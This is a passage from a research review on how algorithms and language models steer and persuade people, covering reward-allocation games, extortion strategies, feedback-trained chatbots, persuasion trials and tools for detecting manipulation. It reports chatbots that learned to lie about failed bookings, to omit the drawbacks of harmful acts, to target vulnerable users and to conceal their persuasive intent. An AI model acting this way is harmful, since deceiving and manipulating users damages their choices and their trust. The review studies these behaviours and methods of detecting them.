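Researchers have also tested algorithms in settings more complex than the two-option task: groups whose members depend on one another, partners who can retaliate, conversations, and a chatbot in public use. But these studies tend to lack other features of the two-option experiments. Some have no trained adversary, some have no real people, and in some the algorithm works for the players' benefit.

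### A shared pool of money

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) applies much the same procedure as Dezfouli and colleagues to groups of four. Each group shares a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, an algorithm divides the pool among the players, and each player decides how much of their share to return. The amount they return grows by 40% and goes back into the pool, and they keep the rest as earnings. The game ends early if the pool is empty.

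A group that returns about 71% of a full pool (1/1.4) refills it completely and can keep about 57 units in every round. This is hard to achieve because the two obvious ways of dividing the pool both fail. Under equal shares, each unit a player returns adds 1.4 units to the pool, but only a quarter of that, 0.35 units, comes back to that player in the next round, so a player gets more by keeping everything. Dividing the pool in proportion to what each player last returned removes that incentive, but anyone who returns nothing once gets nothing in the next round, and is permanently excluded because they have nothing to return.

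The researchers recorded people playing under various mixtures of these two rules and fitted recurrent networks to the records to create virtual players. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to divide the pool among the virtual players, scoring it by the players' total earnings. They tested the agent on 40 new groups, while 120 other groups played under fixed rules.

Under equal shares, only 5% of games lasted the full 40 rounds. Under proportional shares 60% did, but never with all four players still in. The agent kept 65% of games going, more than half of them with all four players, and its groups earned about 150% more than the groups with proportional shares. It divided the pool more evenly when the pool was full and, when it was low, favoured the players who returned the most. It cut off players who kept everything, typically for one to five rounds, then made them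 a generous offer that seemed to bring them back.

So an agent trained on virtual players could steer real groups over 40 rounds. But it had an easier job than the adversary in the two-option task. It did not have to give every player the same total, its offers were real money that everyone could see, and its goal was to make the players richer.

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates the agent by mixing equal and proportional shares. The weight on equal shares is (R/200)²², where R is the size of the pool. When the pool holds 180 units, the weight is only about 0.10, so shares stay nearly proportional until the pool is almost full. In a second experiment, groups earned about as much under this rule as under the agent, and earnings were more equal.

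The team then fitted new virtual players to the games of 453 further groups, some of which had played under the first agent, and trained a second agent against them. This amounts to one round of the retraining that Dezfouli and colleagues had proposed, which the two-option experiments did not include. The first agent had only matched the simple rule, but groups under the second agent earned significantly more than groups under the rule. This looks like a gain from retraining, but the later comparison had twice as many groups, so it could detect a smaller difference, and no experiment compared the two agents directly.

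The players nevertheless preferred the simple rule. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they would rather have played with it again. This may be partly because players under the simple rule read an explanation of how it worked, while players under the agent read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The agent steered people successfully even though they liked it less, but they could not switch to the other system. An agent might do worse if its users could leave.

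In a final experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row. Between the first game and the third, earnings rose under the second agent and fell under proportional shares. The second agent's influence did not fade as players became familiar with it, but they gained from going along with it.

### Machines that learn while people play

The agent in the shared-pool game had finished learning before it played with real people. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) studied machines that learn during the game. A person moves a mouse or a finger to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depends on h, the position of the mouse or finger, and on m, an action by the machine that the person cannot see. The machine has its own cost function, ½m² − hm + h², which is lowest when h and m are both zero.

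The machine can steer the person by making its action depend on theirs. In a made-up example, the bar's height is (h − 1)² + (m − 1)², where h is the person's action and m is the machine's. If the machine always plays m = 0, the person gets the lowest bar at h = 1, where the height is 1. If the machine plays m = −h instead, choosing h = 1 pushes m to −1 and raises the bar to 4. The person's best choice is now h = 0, where the height is 2. The person chose as well as possible both times, but the second choice made the bar twice as tall and brought the machine's cost function to its minimum.

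In the third of three experiments, each with 20 people, the machine found such a rule by trial and error. In each round, it played two trials with slightly different slopes in the relation between m and h, compared its costs, and adjusted the slope in the direction that lowered them. Over ten rounds, play moved close to the machine's optimum, which left the person worse off. The machine's final costs did not differ significantly from the lowest possible ones, although a sample of 20 could easily miss a small difference.

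In the other two experiments, the outcome shifted in the person's favour. In one, the machine reacted to each movement as fast as it could, which in effect let the person lead it. In the other, the machine estimated how the person would respond to it and chose its best reply to that estimate, but the outcome still moved away from its own interest. In the experiment the machine won, it had no model of the person and only measured which of its own strategies worked best for it. This complicates the idea that steering depends on better models of people, since an algorithm that can experiment on someone directly may not need a model of them.

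Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, used a similar kind of probing to help the person. The person and the machine share one cost, but only the person can see it, as the size of a circle. The machine plays one rule, then a slightly different one, and works out from the person's movements where the circle would be smallest. With their settings for the simplest version, the machine's error about its own best action should in theory halve with every round after the first. In experiments with 140 people, play moved toward the person's optimum much as simulations had predicted, both in the simplest version and in three versions with more dimensions.

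Both teams assigned participants their goals, whereas people who are shopping or arguing have their own. Isa and colleagues call the assigned cost a key limitation of their work.

### People who refuse to go along

Unlike people in the bar game, people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can punish the machine. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5.

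William Press and Freeman Dyson had proved that a player in this game can practise a form of extortion. One such strategy never cooperates just after the other player has defected. After the other player has cooperated, it usually cooperates too, but not always: 69% of the time if it also cooperated in the last round, and 54% if it did not. Over a long game this forces the average scores into a fixed relation:

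other player's score − 1 = (extortioner's score − 1) / 3

The other player does best by always cooperating, which gets them about 1.9 points per round and the extortioner about 3.7. If the other player never cooperates, they get 1 point per round.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a program with either an extortionate or a generous strategy, without telling them that the opponent was a computer. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, as the theory requires. But people cooperated with them in only 34% of rounds, compared with 68% for the generous programs, although both kinds gave similar financial reasons to cooperate. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortion refused to cooperate at all. The generous programs earned over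 18% more than the extortionate ones overall.

Refusing to cooperate cost the students money. Against the stronger form of extortion, each ten-percentage-point cut in a person's cooperation rate cost that person about 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents. This revenge was fairly cheap because, under the formula, the extortioner loses about three points for every point the other player gives up. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

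This is the best evidence in these games that people resist, but it has a serious exception. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) repeated the test with 256 students, varying the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether people knew they were playing a computer. When the game lasted 500 rounds and people knew, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26. People cooperated with the extortionate program 68% of the time, about as often as with the generous one. Extortion scored higher only when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer. The two strategies did equally well in the short game against a known computer, and generosity won whenever people did not know.

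Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to demand fairness from a machine, and that they need time to learn that cooperating benefits them. Both conditions are common in everyday software use, since people know they are dealing with a machine and may use it for years. Still, the students who gave in were not deceived about their interests. They accepted a bad bargain because they had learned that 1.9 points is better than 1.

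Research in which people play against other people suggests further limits on resistance to extortion. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who extorted their partners earned less than generous players because the partners fought back, and came out ahead only once the experimenters added a €10 bonus. Power also affects the result. In one condition of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the 13 players in the stronger position who turned to extortion averaged 27.1 cents, while the 16 who did not averaged 22.1. The extortioners' partners saw their average fall from 22.1 to 16.1. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion succeeded only in games where it could be part of a Nash equilibrium, in which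 no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the other games, attempts at extortion only destroyed cooperation.

These extortioners were programs following fixed rules that theorists had worked out, not trained adversaries. A program that could learn might have become more generous once people stopped cooperating, which would have made it both more profitable and less harmful. Resistance can therefore change which behavior is most profitable for a learning system, even when it does not stop the system from influencing people.

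### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Conversation gives a machine far more ways to influence someone than rewards on a screen do. It also makes experiments harder, because a chatbot that learns by trial and error on real people might harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used other language models to play the users.

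The experiments started with small open models that had already had safety training, mainly Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. In each round of training, the model talked to simulated users, collected their approval or disapproval, and learned to produce more of what they had liked. This partly reverses the roles, since the users' feedback trains the model, which influences the users through its replies.

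Harmful tactics appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of the simulated users went ahead.

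The best-known result, from Williams and colleagues, concerns simulated users who ask a chatbot for something like therapy. The researchers made only 2% of the users respond well to encouragement of destructive behaviour, and gave those users backgrounds that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users and to treat the rest properly. The researchers report that the exact wording of the backgrounds did not matter, and that the effect remained even when the backgrounds did not call the users gullible.

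Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. The team also had a second model remove conversations it flagged as harmful. In the booking task, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by casting doubt on the weather.

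The experiment shows what training does when some users reward harmful behaviour, but not how many real users do, because the researchers wrote the simulated users' reactions into the prompts. They concede that the advice setting was unrealistic, since users who took the harmful step always had a good experience. They reply that a small minority of users who reward harm is enough, because the model will learn to identify them during training. That is a good argument if vulnerable people reveal themselves in what they type, but real people probably do so less clearly than simulated users with written character sketches.

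The tactics were also quick. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns of conversation, training became unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with one or two turns. They found nothing like the adversary's strategy in the ten-round trust game, where it patiently built up trust before betraying it.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later trained language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, though the latter may have started from a very small base. The models behaved this way even when instructed to stay truthful. Once again, they did not have to persuade any real people.

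### Systems that real people use

Meta has used this procedure on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained its Meta AI chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a reply. The steps closely match those of the two-option experiment. The team trained an eight-billion-parameter network on a million recorded replies, some with hearts and some without, to predict which replies would get one. They then trained the chatbot using the network's predictions as a reward, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested it on new people.

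Before the main test, the team checked the predictor against ten earlier versions of the chatbot and found a correlation of 0.95 between the predictor's scores and the hearts each version received. They then randomly assigned users to three versions, each of which answered about a million prompts or more.

| Weight on predicted hearts in training | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
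|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | 110 | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | 128 | 2.8% | −16% |

The main result is a 28% increase in hearts, or 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. This increase is too large to be chance. The smaller gain of 9.7% is less certain (p = 0.034), because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though the same user may send many.

Training a chatbot to earn hearts from users unintentionally taught it to say goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With the highest weight on hearts, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed only gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

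But this trick accounts for little of the overall gain. If replies with "bye" kept their doubled chance of a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the total by only about 2%. Most of the other 26 points probably came from the more cheerful tone the team noticed. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Of the studies here, Meta's test comes closest to learned steering in the field, but it only changed how often users tapped a heart. Tapping a heart takes no real effort, and a person who responds that way to a friendly reply has hardly been manipulated. Han and colleagues leave retention and trust, which would be better measures of lasting influence, to future work. They also warn that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model, which would make it difficult to train a system to steer people over months.

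Companion apps, where people talk with an artificial friend or partner, can put far more emotional pressure on people. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) includes an audit of six such apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. The researchers had a GPT model play a human user, chat briefly with each app and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, some pressed the user with questions, and others ignored the goodbye.

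These tactics keep users in a conversation, whereas Meta's chatbot learned to end conversations early. The difference fits the idea that a system learns whatever raises the metric its operator tracks. A system trained to increase time spent in the app could well learn to resist goodbyes. But replies alone cannot show that this happened, since a company can write clinginess into a character's instructions and a language model can copy it from human dialogue. An audit with a simulated user also cannot measure how long a real person would have stayed.

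Training against a model of people has worked in a four-player economy and in a commercial chatbot. Only the third experiment of Chasnov and colleagues had a machine learn, out of sight, to move real people against their interests. That experiment involved 20 people, ten rounds of adjustment and a goal the experimenters had assigned. Whether a system could do the same over months to people pursuing their own goals remains almost untested.

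## What direct measurements of AI persuasion add

The early-warning and sceptical readings both rest on inferences from bare tasks about what AI could do with richer means of influence. In 2025 and 2026, several teams measured one of those means directly by having language models try to change the minds of tens of thousands of people. The dispute therefore depends less than it did on whether results from a task of choosing between two squares generalise to other settings.

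### Models with a hidden goal

Google DeepMind researchers tested their company's Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example how strongly they supported a policy, or how they would split a hypothetical $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one.

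About a third of them then read six cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a covert goal of moving them toward one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative cues, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, they didn't ask for these cues and told it not to deceive people or invent facts.

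The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone who began on the opposite side crossed the midpoint. They counted it as strengthened if someone who did not begin on the opposite side moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Their published counts give these shares:

| Outcome and subject | Cards | Model with a covert goal | Model with a covert goal and instructions to use cues |
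|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened, public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Strengthened, finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Strengthened, health | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Flipped, public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Flipped, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Flipped, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The article reports effects as odds ratios. In finance, 327 people changed sides after talking to the model instructed to use cues and 175 did not, so the odds of changing sides were 1.87. With the cards, 153 changed sides and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54 and the odds ratio is 3.44. The ratio was 2.10 in public policy and 1.42 in health. For strengthened beliefs, the ratios were 4.76 in finance, 1.46 in public policy and 1.04 in health.

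The DeepMind team concluded that manipulation worked best in finance and worst in health, but much of that ranking comes from the cards with which the conversations were compared. The model instructed to use cues strengthened beliefs more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%). However, the health cards, presented as comments from a focus group, were much more convincing than the finance cards, presented as analysts' opinions, which the researchers mention as a partial explanation. The odds ratio of 4.76 for finance therefore shows how much better a conversation worked than one set of cards, and does not show that people are especially easy to manipulate about money.

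Effects on behaviour were smaller. About 40% of people who talked to either version of the model about a policy agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read the cards, but donations did not differ significantly. In finance, about 61% staked a small bonus on their investment plan after talking to the model, compared with 52% after reading the cards. In health, neither measure of behaviour changed significantly.

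Results also differed significantly between countries in 22 of the 24 comparisons involving India and in five of the 12 between the United Kingdom and the United States. Indian participants were more willing to sign, donate or seek advice on policy and health, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. But these comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, and the published odds ratios pool the three countries, so the differences may reflect general habits of answering surveys and giving money more than susceptibility to AI.

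Another language model checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was not. More frequent cues did not reliably predict more success in changing beliefs or behaviour. The two versions changed people's views on policy about equally often. Across all three subjects, the instructions made a significant difference in three of the six comparisons of beliefs and in none of the six comparisons of behaviour.

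Among individual cues, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while maligning a group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. In difficult cases, the automated checker also agreed with human labels only 57% of the time.

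When the team had a language model play the participant, the cues appeared in 64.5% and 22.3% of replies, more than twice as often as with real people. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments, such as those by Williams and colleagues, in which chatbots learn to manipulate simulated users.

The DeepMind team compared the model with cards, so its results cannot separate the effect of a covert goal from the effect of having a conversation. Sabour's smaller trial used a better comparison, a neutral agent that tried to help. Participants played a hypothetical user with set needs and chose among four options before and after at least ten turns of conversation. In the financial scenarios, one product fitted the user's needs and budget, one might not exist, one cost too much, and one had a subscription that would become expensive. The emotional scenarios offered one healthy way of coping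 with a problem, such as criticism at work, and three harmful ones.

| Share of cases in which people switched to a harmful option | Neutral agent | Agent with a covert goal | Agent with a covert goal and a list of psychological tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives a higher figure for the neutral agent in the financial scenarios, 35.8%, which would still leave a large gap. Few people seem to have noticed the manipulation. In the financial scenarios, 13% of those who met the simpler manipulative agent mentioned signs of a hidden motive unprompted, as did 29% of those who met the agent with the list of tactics. The tactics apparently made the agent's manipulation easier to notice without leading more people to harmful options.

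The trial had only 233 participants across six groups, and the agents knew each person's personality traits. The products had no brand names, and the money belonged to an imaginary user. People may have followed bad advice partly because they had no earlier opinion and little to lose, like the players choosing between two squares.

### Persuasion by volume of information

Political opinions are a harder test because people usually hold them before the conversation starts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, they moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

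The team then measured what made the models more persuasive.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt to persuade | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a model that predicts belief change, for open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies in the same way, for leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

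Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. A developer's choices after the main training can therefore matter more than a tenfold increase in scale.

The experiments in the third and fourth rows come close to testing a learner model in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's belief would move. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move the person's belief furthest. This raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, but it added little to models that were already persuasive.

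The researchers consider this a lower bound because the predictor chose only among replies that the chatbot had written under the same instructions. The chatbot also did not learn to plan a whole conversation, unlike the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues, which learned to plan a whole session. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that predicting people's reactions will multiply an AI's influence. The small gain from personal information is also evidence against the claim that data about individuals will make AI much more persuasive, at least in a single political conversation.

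The number of checkable factual claims was the best predictor of persuasion. It accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Prompts for moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, were less persuasive than the basic prompt.

More claims also meant more false ones. Automated fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the newer version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% accuracy when it was told to use facts. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making many claims, and it is a problem even if nobody intends to deceive.

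If the volume of information is what persuades people, AI has an advantage over human speakers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in text conversations in which participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. AI moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, 7.2 for the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for random online workers.

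The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then moved opinions by 9.7 points, which was not significantly more than before and 4.1 points less than the AI did.

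In a second test, Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the restriction, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

Participants also rated the slower AI's arguments about 12 points lower and said they had learned less. Their sense of being understood fell by only about seven points, and they found the slower AI more human. This suggests that the AI had persuaded people mainly through information and less through rapport. But the restriction changed the length, speed and number of claims together, so the test cannot show which mattered most. Long, fast messages may also leave people less time to think of objections.

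Participants' sense of whether a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05. An argument can seem easy to check and still contain errors that the listener is unlikely to catch.

AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money. Canvassers from a firm that had collected donations for Save the Children for seven years competed with a model to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. People who spoke to canvassers gave about 7 pence more than people who had chatted about something neutral, and those who spoke to the AI gave about 21 pence more. The money was real, but the amounts were about as small as those in the steering experiments.

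Changing an opinion and getting someone to act may require different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Information about the issue changed opinions the most but raised the signing rate the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that combined all the strategies, including appeals to emotion and help with planning when to act, raised the signing rate by 23.7 points.

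The team found no correlation between a condition's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, the team could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But another result also suggests that the two effects are separate. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who did. The AI may have persuaded the first group and prompted the second to act on views they already held.

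### Paid attention and fading effects

The people in all these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money, so they had a reason to keep reading. A voter who gets the same messages on a phone can delete them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle to using AI to change behaviour. Outside a study, a system that people use every day could easily have more influence than a slightly more persuasive one they ignore.

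The effects also faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes changes in moral judgements that lasted at least two weeks, but political opinions last much longer than either period. The 2026 comparison with human experts had the longest follow-up, five to ten months. Among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

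These results partly support each reading of the steering experiments. AI shifts existing beliefs by more than sceptics would expect, but about six sevenths of the effect had gone at the follow-up. A small lasting effect could matter if it reached millions of people, and a campaign in the last week before an election could work even if the effect faded soon afterwards. Repeated conversations might renew the effect, or people might tire of them. The political experiments above mostly measured the effect of a single conversation, but the dataset described in *Talk2AI* (2026) follows 770 Italian adults through four waves of conversations with AI and could help researchers find out what repetition does.

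In all the persuasion and manipulation experiments described here, the researchers also gave the models their goals, so the experiments show what a model can do when told to promote a fund or a policy, not how often a deployed assistant would adopt such a goal. The model that used manipulative cues in 8.8% of its replies had not been told to use them, but it had been given a covert goal. Ethical rules required the DeepMind studies to use fictitious funds and supplements, so nobody lost savings or took a harmful pill.

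### Whether persuasion and steering work in the same way

Steering by feedback works through the outcomes a person experiences, whereas the political chatbots worked mainly through what they told people. Someone can accept a claim about housing policy without experiencing any outcome, and the chatbots did not need a model of how people learn from rewards.

In both methods, one party selects the evidence. Suppose ten guests have reviewed a hotel, five of them favourably. A person who reads all ten reviews and estimates the chance of a good stay as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of favourable reviews and n is the number read, would get 6/12, or 50%. If a chatbot quotes only the five favourable reviews, the same rule gives 6/7, or about 86%. The quotations are all genuine, as are the rewards in the two-option task, but the selection creates a false impression.

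Unlike the player, the guest can look up the other reviews, and anyone who knows that the chatbot works for the hotel will expect it to leave some out. A covert goal removes that suspicion. People in Sabour's trial thought they were getting neutral advice, which may help explain why the manipulative agents did so well without a list of tactics.

Much of the measured persuasion may not be manipulation. The DeepMind team calls its measure of belief change "persuasive efficacy" because both fair arguments and manipulative cues could have contributed to the change. False claims that people cannot recognise as false are a clearer problem, but they work more because people lack knowledge and time than because people learn from rewards.

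Strong persuasion results therefore support the broad concern that AI can move people's beliefs and choices by a worrying amount, but they do not confirm the specific claim that AI will find and exploit biases in how people learn. Even if steering stopped at 70%, or disappeared when the stakes rose, a chatbot could still change minds by supplying more claims than people have time to check.

Researchers could test whether the people most easily steered by an adversary in the two-option task are also the most easily persuaded by a chatbot. Each participant would play the task against an adversary and, on other days, discuss several political issues with a chatbot. About 200 people would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.2 between how far the adversary steered them and how far the chatbot moved their opinions. Each person would need several conversations because the opinion change after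 one is a noisy measure. A clear correlation would suggest a shared weakness, which one kind of system could detect from the other's records. The study by Eckstein and colleagues gives some reason to expect a weak correlation, because even between two simple reward-learning tasks, people's results on one did not predict their results on the other.

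## Whether steering can be detected

People whom an algorithm is steering can judge only from their own experience. An outside auditor may have records of many people's behavior, and an auditor with access to the system can also see what its designers trained it to do and which rewards it assigned.

### What people notice

The steering experiments did not measure whether players noticed the steering, but players had little chance of detecting it by counting rewards. Under RaCaS, the hand-written algorithm, a typical player found about 19 rewards in 70 visits to the target. Random timing would produce 17.5 on average, and luck often shifts that number by three or four. Even a player who notices that every fifth click is rewarded may not realise that the pattern is meant to keep them on one square.

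Research on shopping gives better evidence of what people notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better than the rest, and a person choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five leading language models. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

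| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of people who interacted with the openly persuasive model reported any bias, as did 14.6% of those who interacted with the one with concealed intent. People who did notice a bias usually named the right books, so the main failure was that most never became suspicious. However, the model persuaded far fewer people when its intent was concealed.

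The placement conditions are closest to the steering experiments, since the software changed only the order of the books. Almost nobody identified the sponsored books, but placement also had little effect on what people chose, so these results can't show whether people would notice a reordering that strongly affected their choices.

The persuasive models worked partly by underselling the alternatives. The best predictors of a shopper choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and short, flat descriptions of them. To notice this, a shopper would have to imagine what a neutral assistant would have written. A player in the two-option task has a similar problem, because they can't see the rewards on the square they didn't choose.

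People might check more carefully for steering if they had more to lose. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue from earlier research that people often accept an AI's suggestions without scrutiny in low-risk tasks, such as choosing a film, and inspect them more closely when mistakes could have serious consequences. They add that people in a hurry may skip the checks even when the risk is high. Their own experiments used simulated decisions and did not test how often real people would catch a manipulator.

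### Whether noticing reduces the effect

The warning and labels in the book experiment roughly doubled the detection score, yet more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book. The share who did so fell by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The published standard errors imply a margin of about seven points either way, so the warning may have helped a little or not at all. When Salvi and colleagues later revealed which books the system had promoted, the share of people who preferred their book to a dollar fell by about five points in each persuasion condition. Most of those who had preferred the book still did, which is not necessarily a mistake, since a sponsored book can be good.

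Warnings during a conversation were more effective. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics at fixed points. For example, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. In some groups, a separate model checked each reply, and a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when the model detected a tactic. People who saw warnings they could dismiss followed 53.7% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% in the group without warnings.

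Participants could also flag any message they considered manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The warnings did not significantly increase flagging or the awareness people reported afterwards. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate. This fits some of their other results, in which people flagged the chatbot's claims to human experiences more often than its flattery (14% of the time compared with 4%) but followed the accompanying suggestions at similar rates (73% and 77%).

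Simpler explanations could account for part of this. Once the dog had barked, a participant had little reason to press a button as well. The barking may also have made people warier of every suggestion, and checking how often they accepted harmless ones could show whether it did. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because each group had about 30 people. When participants had to write a reply to each warning, compliance was 63%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two figures.

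*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports the largest benefit. Its 488 participants sought advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the interface named the model's tactics, highlighted the relevant words and explained the incentive behind them. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less toward the model's objective than the beliefs of those who saw no explanations. One participant in a pilot study described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". Others recognised the early model as manipulative without help, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

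Explaining to people how an influence works may therefore help more than telling them it exists. But people can withhold a belief more easily than a choice, and those who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may be reluctant to report that it changed their minds.

All of this evidence concerns language or shopping, where people can inspect what they are shown. To test awareness in the two-option task, researchers could warn half the players and ask everyone afterwards whether something had been arranging the rewards. They would also need a group with random rewards, because people see patterns in chance. The share of that group who suspected steering would be the false-alarm rate.

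### An audit based on records of behaviour

George and colleagues propose a method that does not depend on anyone noticing. In *Attractor Inversion*, they describe it as the first deployable framework for detecting reward schedules that covertly steer people. It works in four steps:

1. Fit a very small recurrent network to each person's choices and rewards. The network has four internal units, a size that won in all 25 rounds of cross-validation.
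2. Feed the fitted network the same event again and again, in this case a choice of one particular option followed by no reward.
3. Find the state at which the network stops changing. This is the fixed point, the state toward which the person's behaviour would settle if the rewards never came.
4. Compare that state with its normal range among people whom nobody is steering, and flag anyone who has drifted outside it.

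Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*, explain how to find such a point. If h is the network's state, x the repeated event and F the rule that produces the next state, a computer searches for the h that minimises

|h − F(h, x)|²

When this quantity is zero, the event leaves the state as it was.

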